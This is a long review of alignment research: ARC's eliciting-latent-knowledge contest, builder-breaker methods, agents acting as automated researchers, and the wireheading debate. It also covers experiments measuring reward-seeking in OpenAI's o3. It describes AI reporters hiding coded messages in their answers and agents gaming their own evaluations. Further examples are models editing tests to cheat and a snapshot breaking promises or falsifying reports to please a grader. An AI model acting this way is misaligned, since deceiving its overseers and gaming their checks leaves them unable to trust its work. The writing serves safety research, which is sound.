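### Sensors and experiments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a total of $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four of the researchers who had proposed strategies before the contest opened. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to several early ideas, which relied on extra sensors or experiments.

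One idea was to install sensors that the AI never has to predict and show their readings to the people who label the clips. The breaker replies that a human simulator can predict those readings too, then work out what a person would conclude from all of them. Another idea was to train the AI to predict what any sensor would show from a description of it, then ask about many sensors that nobody has built. But every sensor in the training data exists. If the AI can tell which sensors exist, it may take the description of an imaginary one only as a sign that somebody has put something odd into the data, and base its prediction on that.

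People could also look for tampering afterwards. A second AI might design an experiment to expose it, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. But the experiment could itself involve tampering and produce convincing evidence of a problem in a safe vault. The builder can reply that exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so people would treat a vault as suspicious if a short sequence of actions could produce evidence of tampering.

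To break this, ARC imagines an AI that can spend 10N + 100 steps tampering so that undoing its work takes N steps. A simple attempt has N = 10.

| State of the vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to produce evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 200 (by tampering from scratch) |
| Tampered with, N = 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Tampered with, N = 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Tampered with, N = 300 | 3,100 | 300 |

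ARC uses N = 100 and says that 100 steps is more than it would take to tamper from scratch. Its own figures don't clearly support this, because the simple attempt takes 200 steps, and even N = 0 would take 100. The vault with N = 100 would still look more suspicious than an untouched one. The argument works for any N above 200, such as 300, where the most thoroughly compromised vault looks the safest. If the AI could also fake new evidence in that vault in 200 steps, the two vaults would look equally safe, and the test would still fail. The proposal fails despite ARC's slip, but the slip shows why a breaker should write out the numbers.

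The last of these early ideas was to recognise invisible tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. The two action sequences might begin alike or differ by a single step. ARC's extreme counterexample is an AI that starts by computing a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of them changes. It then installs a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions stop matching the hash. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would stop the AI, so no tampering would occur. Nobody expects an AI to do exactly this, but a milder version of the problem would arise in an environment so chaotic that changing one early action ruins all the later ones.

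### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The direct translator answers differently depending on whether the diamond is real or the camera shows a faked picture of one, while the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases. Some entrants therefore wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that a person would find consistent with the video, then answering as if that story were true. Its answers vary a lot but don't reveal whether the diamond was stolen.

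The natural improvement is to ask for answers that contain useful information. Developers train a second AI to do a task using the reporter's answers, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when the second AI succeeds. This was by far the most popular idea among the prizewinners. ARC's list credits 18 people with versions of it, in 16 entries.

The breaker replies that the reporter can hide messages in its answers. If it has eight ways to say "yes", its choice of wording can carry three bits of information, so a thousand answers can carry 3,000 bits without conveying anything true about the diamond. The builder can prevent this by allowing only the bare words "yes" and "no". But people don't know the answers to many questions, and the reporter can use its answers to these as a code as well. Suppose the true answer to some kind of question is "no" 99%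 of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.08 bits on average, while an answer that the reporter chooses freely can carry a whole bit, so the reward favours made-up answers.

ARC thought that such channels would almost always exist and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed because of them. Better entries also checked the reporter's answers against one another, so that it could not invent each one separately. The reporter then has to encode its message in the choice of a whole consistent story. The simplest way is to use facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A builder can exclude irrelevant questions like that. However, if tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it took place. The reporter can therefore use its answer to that question, which is the one the developers most want answered honestly,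 as part of the code.

Computing such a code may be too hard. ARC accepted that the breaker needed a substantive extra assumption here, so it awarded prizes to these proposals.

### A reporter whose answers change smoothly

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should change its answers only slightly. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting up a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. This takes 1 second the first time, half a second the second time, and so on, until the ninth attempt takes 1/256 of a second and the tenth 1/512. A camera that takes 300 pictures a second will catch the ninth screen going up but can miss the tenth. The direct translator reports every time that the diamond is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer for the first nine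 robberies but reports that the diamond is safe after the tenth, even though that robbery is almost identical to the ninth.

To penalise such jumps, developers need to measure how much the world has changed. They could use the change in the predictor's internal state, but this can be misleading if the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but can completely change the world it describes. An honest reporter then has to jump too, and the penalty may favour the simulator.

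Developers could try to train a predictor whose internal states do change smoothly. This is difficult because the world itself doesn't always change smoothly. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can decide which side of a ridge it lands on a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that made the direct translator reliably smoother than the simulator, but it didn't prove that none exists.

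### A reporter for each stage of training

Several entrants, including Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, suggested starting with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers would then train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last and with its own reporter, and penalise the difference between one reporter and the next. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it that way.

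Suppose, with invented numbers, that adapting an honest reporter to the next predictor takes 1 million new parameters, and replacing it with a human simulator takes 10 million. A preference for fewer new parameters would then select the honest reporter at every step, as long as the predictors change gradually.

The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might at first follow individual cells and later also reason directly about gliders. Its predictions can still change smoothly if it averages the two methods and gives the new one a weight of only 1% at first. But the honest reporter suddenly needs a complete translation for the new method, however small its weight. If that takes a billion parameters and a human simulator takes 10 million, adding the simulator uses fewer parameters. The finished reporter may be honest about whatever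 the predictor works out with cells and imitate a human about the rest.

A predictor might have its own way of converting between the two methods, which an honest reporter could reuse. ARC replies that the predictor might gain more by using the same parameters to improve the new method. That is possible, but it adds another pessimistic assumption.

### What the entries show

Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said that it had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. This suggests that the method may be teachable, since people who had read one report reproduced much of what ARC had thought of privately. It also suggests that adding entrants may not produce many new ideas. However, all the entrants had read the same examples, which could partly explain their agreement.

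The best single case is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had almost no formal technical education and had never written his own machine-learning code. After 10 to 15 hours, he thought he understood why the problem was hard but wasn't clearly on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15, he had proposals that would have earned him $15,000 from ARC if he had not been on its board. He did not think they were substantive progress on alignment. He also already knew the judges, had spent a great deal of time discussing AI safety, some of it with Christiano, and had asked questions about a draft of the ELK report.

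An ARC researcher suggested a rough standard for newcomers: someone with a technical degree and no alignment experience would look like a fairly good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, with a third of that time spent reading the report and a third resolving confusions. Karnofsky met that standard without a technical degree. The researcher guessed that many established alignment researchers could produce a decent proposal in under an hour.

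However, Yudkowsky's claim is about noticing dangers, which is the breaker's job. Entrants mostly proposed strategies, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did most of the breaking. The rules offered money for new counterexamples, but ARC credits entrants with their strategies and describes the counterexamples without saying who found them. It reports that "several" submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but it doesn't count the counterexamples separately.

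One counterexample is credited to an outsider, Rohin Shah, who independently proposed predicting imaginary sensors and also worked out how the idea could fail. He spent about five hours getting to know the ELK report and then roughly an hour on the proposal and its counterexample, which Christiano later clarified. The year before, he had doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions. He reported drawing on his background in alignment and computer science much more for the counterexample than for the proposal. Similarly, a machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience came up with two strategies but no counterexamples after two hours of reading.

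Some readers also acted as breakers in the discussion of the contest. One pointed out that the story of the careful robber seemed to need tampering in the training data, and offered a version that did not. Others questioned particular steps in the report's arguments. These readers made modest refinements to ARC's counterexamples but exposed no difficulty that ARC had missed.

ARC's counterexamples to some entries were also weaker than usual. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a human would see. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor itself simulates the human and stores only what the human's answers require. The most straightforward way to do this is to search through every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure that there was a feasible shortcut, so a builder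 could reasonably have challenged the counterexample.

The contest is therefore good evidence that outsiders can learn the builder's role from a written report, but weak evidence about whether they can learn the breaker's. Nobody gave a similar group the same problem without the rules, so the results don't show how much was due to the rules and how much to the ability of the people who chose to enter.

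### A guide to thinking of counterexamples

Under the published rules, a player proposes strategies and looks for counterexamples, but the rules don't cover how to think of either. Mark Xu, who wrote the ELK report with Christiano and Cotra, tried to explain this in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws mostly on long conversations with Christiano. Xu describes theoretical research as closer to experimental work, with thought experiments and small calculations in place of data. He thinks many people instead picture a theorist sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives.

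He divides the work into four activities:

1. Decide what should happen in realistic cases.
2. Turn this into requirements for cases simple enough to work through by hand.
3. State a general algorithm that meets those requirements.
4. Look for cases where the algorithm does something unwanted.

A researcher moves between them constantly. Xu often spends a day or two on one and would start to worry after about three days without switching. He gives questions to ask for each, most often some form of "Can I be more specific?" If an algorithm only seems broken, he advises continuing until the researcher can say exactly why.

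Xu calls quick attempts at the real problem "potshots", and he counts most of the strategies in the ELK report among them. He and his colleagues thought that one of them might well work. None did, but they learned from the failures where the difficulties were likely to be. The slower work then starts with cases that one can write down completely.

One of his examples has two cameras, x and y. Let d mean that the diamond is present, and let hₓ and hᵧ mean that someone has hacked each camera to show it. Then

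x = d OR hₓ,  y = d OR hᵧ.

A good translator reports d, while a bad one reports "x AND y", which is also true if there is no diamond and someone has hacked both cameras. Suppose that a single hack h always affects both cameras. The equations become x = d OR h and y = d OR h, and swapping d with h leaves them unchanged, so no rule based only on this structure can distinguish a diamond from a hack. Xu responds by asking what structure the real case has that the simple one lacks, not by concluding that the real problem is hopeless. His question gives the builder something definite to look for.

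In Xu's experience, finding a counterexample is generally much easier than the other activities, because by then the researcher has a precise algorithm and a precise idea of what it should do. This doesn't help much with teaching the breaker's role, because most of the skill has gone into the earlier stages. For those, Xu advises solving many examples by hand to build intuition. He gives no worked examples for the last two activities because they would need too much background. His epigraph, in which Harry Potter asks where new algorithms come from and is told that books on writing won't make anyone a famous playwright, is not very hopeful about teaching either.

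The guide shows that an experienced player can describe much of what he does. Xu reports no results from people who have used it, so it is unclear whether the description helps beginners.

### Game trees for trainees

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the work on natural latents, turned the game into a classroom exercise. In 2022 he taught it to trainees in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. One trainee described the sessions in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

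In the Alignment Game Tree, two or three people share a document. One lists as many alignment proposals as possible, and the others write objections underneath. The proposer adds patches below the objections, the critics object to the patches, and the document grows into a tree. Wentworth told the groups to aim for breadth over depth. The trainee found that working quickly required already knowing many proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that beginners look up descriptions as they go.

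Four weeks later the trainees played again and looked for failures that recurred across different proposals. Wentworth regards these as the core problems that researchers have to face directly. In this second round the trainees practised getting from counterexamples to hard problems, a step that the published rules of ARC's game leave mostly to judgement. But Wentworth had asked them to look beforehand at parts of Yudkowsky's list of lethal difficulties, or at posts explaining why popular proposals fail. If failures from that reading appeared in their trees, the trainees may have remembered them rather than discovered them through the game.

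A surviving document, *Alignment Game Tree*, shows the kind of proposals and objections that players write. One proposal is to have a model learn human values from the world without labelled examples, and then train a second model to pursue them. A critic asks, "How do we know we've trained this properly?" Another objection is that the proposal does not solve inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the goal that its training rewards. Both objections are sensible, but neither is a counterexample in ARC's sense, because nobody describes a particular world and the bad model that training would produce in it. Breadth has a drawback here, because a critic who moves on after one line never finds out whether the objection could be answered.

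The evidence that the training works is Wentworth's own impression. He thinks that most newcomers begin with one of a few bad ideas and take about five years to reach plausibly useful work. He believes that actively looking for flaws in one's own plans can make this much faster, and he gives the builder-breaker method and the game tree as examples of how to do it. After teaching about a dozen people in the summer of 2022, he guessed that the programme had saved the typical participant about three years, but called this guess very tentative and subjective. He had no comparison group and was judging his own students.

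The summer programme also tested something closer to Yudkowsky's skill. Trainees spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth thought these sessions took too much effort for most groups to copy. One reader worried that trainees would end up thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Another thought that newcomers who get used to hearing why an idea fails may stop checking whether the reason is right, which would make them worse breakers. Wentworth replied that he gave trainees little direct feedback on their ideas for that reason. He also said that some of them could accurately predict what he would think and still disagree with him.

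The trainee who described the autumn sessions said that the sessions had helped with some research skills, but that several exercises were too hard to finish in the time. The trainee reported no new failure or research result from either game tree. So there is no measured evidence yet that such exercises make people better at foreseeing problems. Teachers could collect some fairly easily by giving trained and untrained groups the same unpublished proposals and counting how many of the known flaws each group found.

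### Language models as players

Researchers have made measurements of that kind for AI systems, though mainly for the builder's role. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered,

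(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap, for a score of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

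When the agents chose their own directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, much as the contest's entrants had. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and produced better results. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

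In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI and human builders more directly. They chose ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them.

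For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves.

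These agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning methods became more unusual than the human ideas. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method for power-seeking did much better, and the one for sycophancy did worse.

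In the terms of ARC's game, the agents were the builder and a fixed set of benchmarks served as the breaker. The researchers had to know what the failure was before the agents could start. Chen and colleagues set eliciting latent knowledge aside as too hard to supervise, and they list unknown failures as a problem their approach can't yet handle, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark.

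The agents did some breaking by accident. In the weak-to-strong experiments, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher. On programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns. Achieving the measured goal in a way that defeats its purpose is the breaker's most general move, which ARC described in its contest rules as "you get what you train for". Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by luck. An AI that can find loopholes in its own evaluation might be useful for finding them in other people's proposals, but neither study included that task.

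It would also be harder to score. A breaker's success depends on whether a story is plausible, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that human judgement is systematically unreliable on many such questions. Training an AI to win people's approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so if a thousand copies fail to find a counterexample, that could be much weaker evidence that none exists than if a thousand independent people had failed.

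*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) begins to measure how well models can do the breaker's job. It contains 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, each rated for overall quality. One test asks models to rank two critiques of the same argument. More capable models generally got the order right more often, but letting models reason at length before answering usually did not help. A breaker also has to think of objections, which is harder to test than judging objections somebody else has written.

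## Wireheading: worst cases or likely cases?

Under ARC's rules, a counterexample only has to be possible, so players can agree that a failure could happen and still disagree about whether to abandon the proposal. The clearest such dispute concerns wireheading, in which an AI comes to pursue its feedback instead of what its developers meant the feedback to teach. Researchers argued about it in writing in 2022, and by 2026 they could look for something close to it in trained models.

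### Why feedback alone can't prevent it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. Training then makes the highly rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a meter gives a cleaning robot 1 point when the room is clean and 0 when it is dirty. The robot could learn to value either a clean room or a high reading on the meter. As long as the meter works, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

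If the robot ever jams the meter at 10, it gets a reward of 10 while the room stays dirty. A robot that values high readings would expect this reward, but the reward doesn't match how clean the room is. The one experience that could distinguish the two goals therefore favours the wrong goal of high readings over cleanliness.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Abram Demski, 2022) treats wireheading as one case of a very common counterexample. An AI may learn a precise model of the feedback process instead of the intended lesson, because the feedback fits both, and it may then start to manipulate the feedback. The human simulator in the ELK report is another case. Demski, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, thinks any robust plan for AI safety must show convincingly that the AI won't manipulate its feedback.

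He credits Everitt and colleagues with significant progress in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They propose giving feedback on situations the AI is not in. For example, while the meter still works, people imagine a dirty room with the meter jammed at 10 and rate it 0. If the robot's goal were high readings, the rating would be 10, so the 0 is evidence against that goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't supply this evidence because the robot only gets feedback on its current situation.

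The robot might instead have learned to value high ratings from the people who judge these imaginary scenes. That goal fits every rating they give, including the 0. A capable AI with this goal would manipulate the judges rather than the meter. Everitt and colleagues' proposal defeats one version of the counterexample, but the breaker can respond with a similar one.

### Demski's version of the game

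Demski finds it more useful to think of the game as cooperative than as a contest. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The builder guards against overlooking a plan that would work, and the breaker guards against accepting one that would fail.

The builder has to construct an argument for safety that derives a meaningful guarantee from explicit assumptions. These should be as few and as plausible as possible, because small doubts about each assumption add up.

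Redundant arguments for safety help when an assumption might be wrong. Demski imagines three arguments, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions. If one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption is independently 90% likely to be true, a single argument has an 81% chance of being sound, but there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the three is. He warns that the number of arguments is easy to inflate, since a paper could include many redundant arguments without any of them being convincing.

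His version, unlike ARC's, also allows conclusions about probability. Suppose a builder's plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore that possibility. An unlikely counterexample may still matter if it is one of many similar ones, because together they could be too likely to dismiss.

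Demski wants a breaker's objections to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. He takes it as a good sign if the breaker can find only a fiddly technical problem with an informal plan, since the breaker would have attacked the basic idea if it had looked hopeless. The players should then make the plan more formal so they can judge it properly.

ARC played the game on one sub-problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Demski recommends also playing it, at least for a while, with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe. The field has a list of established sub-problems, such as specifying values and limiting an AI's side effects, but no plan that fits their solutions together, so someone who picks one can't be confident that solving it will contribute to a plan that works. A commenter agreed and added that nobody had yet split alignment into even two parts that people could work on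 separately.

Playing on whole plans also exposes vague terms. Words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep coming up, and eventually the players can't judge a plan without defining them more precisely. Demski uses this to decide where to do deconfusion. The LessWrong page *Deconfusion*, quoting Yudkowsky's institute, describes this kind of research as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

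Demski gives "too much optimization" as an example of a term that somebody has made precise. A quantilizer is an AI that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take, rather than choosing the best action it can find. This makes any given catastrophe at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the AI acted like that person. If the person would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. Demski admires this guarantee because it doesn't require a definition of catastrophe.

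Demski also warns that readers can mistake a breaker's "could" for "will". He says the claim is only that the reward signal cannot rule out wireheading, but someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that the field confidently expects AIs trained by reinforcement learning to wirehead. In his view, a plan that relied on AIs wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that assumed they never would, and the breaker would ask what happens if they don't wirehead.

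### Turner's objection

Alignment researcher Alex Turner replied in the comments on Demski's post. He had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that RL doesn't by default produce agents that want reward. His main complaint was that the game encourages people to accept one speculative danger after another as a constraint. Each constraint excludes some approaches, until researchers are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the real problem. He gave the hope for worst-case guarantees as an example.

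To show what they might miss, Turner described a simple way to train an AI that wants diamonds. The training starts with a model that has learned by predicting data and imitating people. He conjectured that this model would know about training processes in general but wouldn't model its own in detail. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects.

The result depends on which parts of the network the first updates strengthen. If they strengthen a concept of diamonds, the AI will soon earn most of the available reward by acting on that concept. Later updates will then do little to build up a part of the network that models the reward process, so an early concern for diamonds could keep a concern for reward from developing.

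Turner admitted that this argument might fail, but he objected that people usually respond to that possibility by concluding that basic reinforcement learning won't work and designing complicated schemes to prevent an AI from modelling its feedback. He would rather ask which training conditions make an AI model its feedback precisely. If researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities as they stand. But when an uncertainty is large and they can reduce it, they may discard the most promising approach if they treat the danger as settled.

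He proposed an experiment in which researchers would take a model trained by imitation, use interpretability tools to find the concepts that influence its decisions, and watch how reinforcement learning connects those concepts to its behaviour. He also questioned Demski's claim that betting on wireheading is about as hopeless as betting against it. He thought the two bets needn't be equally likely to fail, and that a plan which assumed agents wouldn't wirehead had a better chance.

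### Demski's answers and where the exchange ended

Demski replied that a builder may make this argument. He compared the game to a search through a tree of possibilities, in which a counterexample lowers the estimated value of a branch and researchers can return to it when they get stuck elsewhere. In his view, people who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing the game badly. Turner accepted this distinction between the game and how people play it, and said he was criticising the process as he remembered people practising it, not an ideal version or necessarily Demski's own use.

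Demski also accepted that if the breaker exposes an assumption that an experiment can test, the builder may respond by running the experiment. Turner said this had been most of his point. But Demski admitted to a bias against such evidence, because he couldn't see how to generalise confidently from today's models to much more capable ones. He compared this to trying to learn what lies beyond a hill by examining only the near side.

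He expected a change because a very large network may, before any training, already contain small parts that happen to implement many different strategies, including the pursuit of reward. Turner's argument that the model starts without a reward-seeking strategy would then fail, and training would have to favour the right part over the wrong one.

Turner doubted this because he expected gradient descent to favour simple features over a detailed model of the training process. Demski thought nobody had yet made this argument work, because the simplest program that fits a large amount of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. He would consider the problem of AIs that hide their real goals basically solved if somebody found a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded such models and was compatible with everything else a safe AI needs.

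They also disagreed about what happens if an AI acquires both goals. Turner thought this would be acceptable, because an agent can value several things. Demski replied that it depends on how the agent combines them. For example, an agent might be 51% confident in one goal and 49% in another, and have to choose between two actions, one scoring 2 on the first goal and 1 on the second, and the other scoring the reverse. An agent that maximises its expected score would always take the action that suits the more likely goal, because that gives 1.51 instead of 1.49. An agent that bargains between its goals would divide its choices evenly. Demski saw no reason to expect deep reinforcement learning to produce an agent that bargains by default.

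In his last comment, Turner said an AI might eventually model its training and perhaps deceive people, but he did not expect this right away. Simple features would form first and shape what the AI learned later. Several motives would then influence its planning, and most of them would weigh against a plan that served only one. He also pointed out that the story about a reward-seeking part of the network applies to every loss function. If it were right, no loss function would be safe, and he did not think Demski believed that.

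Demski didn't answer in the thread, but he had already said that he expected developers to need loss functions that depend on a network's internals as well as its outputs. He could therefore have accepted much of Turner's conclusion for feedback on behaviour. The builder in the ELK report had turned to penalties on how a reporter works for a similar reason. By the end, Demski and Turner agreed that experiments belong in the game but disagreed about how much an experiment could prove.

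### How common, or whether at all?

Part of their disagreement comes from mixing different reasons for considering the worst case. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had tried to separate these reasons the year before in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He wrote the post after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

One reason to consider worst cases applies when something is working against you. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that wants to harm them, the AI will look for a plan whose danger they miss, so it doesn't matter that such plans are rare.

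Gradient descent is not an adversary of this kind, so if half of the models that training could find are safe, the developers have about a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk depends on how common the dangerous models are, "not whether they exist at all". A breaker who describes a bad model has shown only that it exists, while Turner was in effect asking how often training would produce it.

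The two cases can occur one after the other. Training isn't aimed at producing an AI that wants to control its own reward, but once it has produced one, that AI will look for weaknesses in the developers' safeguards. A builder may therefore argue from probabilities about which model training will find, but not about whether people could catch a wireheading AI afterwards.

Researchers may also assume the worst to make a solution general, which is close to ARC's own reasons. Shlegeris compares these researchers to cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers don't think this is usually true, but a method that works under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening. Objecting that a worst-case assumption is far-fetched therefore misunderstands its purpose. A better objection would be that it makes the problem impossible to solve.

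Shlegeris's remaining reasons concern how to direct effort. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as research progresses, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so an optimist should concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect. He also thinks it is worthwhile for some people to work on dangers that are each unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data, because there may be a hundred equally plausible ones. He adds Ryan Greenblatt's point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

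A counterexample about wireheading is a sound reason to reject a claim that feedback guarantees a safe AI, but it does not show that reinforcement learning usually produces a dangerous one. Researchers would have to study trained models to find out whether it does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

This is hard to do by observation, because when the grader (the automated process that scores an AI's work) rewards the intended behaviour, an AI that aims to score well behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two aims by changing what a model believes. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than wireheading, since a reward-seeking model needn't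 tamper with anything.

The team, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. For a style f, the researchers measured

(rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

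Each copy of the model was trained on about 9,200 documents, which describe the grader and the users as having opposite preferences. They describe both because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users have the same one. This information is in the training data rather than the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

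They checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers thought their training hadn't fully overcome this.

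They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each snapshot they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. The balance between the other three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets.

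A more worrying experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would have let it complete the task. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
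|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so that information did not make it dishonest. But it became much more honest when the documents said that the grader would reward honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it to finish the task. In a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was again small early in training and large later.

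Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the version that cheats. The documents never mentioned the particular ways these models had learned to cheat, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

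### What this settles between Demski and Turner

The o3 results confirm the breaker's basic claim that reinforcement learning can make a model prioritize its grader over the people the grader is supposed to represent. This happened without anyone intending it, so a builder can no longer dismiss the counterexample as fanciful.

They also support Turner's view that researchers could investigate the question by experiment. Something like the experiment he proposed has since been run. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments where cheating is easy differently from other environments. This difference grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not put into words. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of graders, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

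Turner had hoped that an AI that learned a good concept early would develop little concern for reward. The o3 run isn't a fair test of this hope, because it lacked safety training and nobody designed its early stages to establish such a concept. The late rise in reward-seeking fits his expectation that an AI wouldn't model its training right away, but it also shows that a model can become more concerned with its grader long after the early updates.

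Other results suggest that a builder might still have a response. OpenAI's alignment blog reports evidence that reinforcement learning on a small number of realistic conversations can teach traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, that carry over to other situations. Reward-seeking is also only one of several motives that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of these motives and says it is "far from certain" that any will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers word the training instructions so that behaviour they would otherwise not want, such as cheating on a test, counts as following them. Cheating under those instructions is less likely to teach a model to disobey its developers.

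Demski's doubt about stronger models remains. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and they are unsure whether future models will fail to notice a planted belief. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research said that we cannot tell from evaluations of today's models what the next generation will do. Its first priority was therefore to study how training trends shape behaviour.

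One way to predict behaviour that hasn't yet appeared is to find out which features of training make a motive spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Shlegeris and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the effects of these features, and checked it on several training set-ups and models. They wanted a shared way to test the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, such as those Turner and Demski had exchanged.

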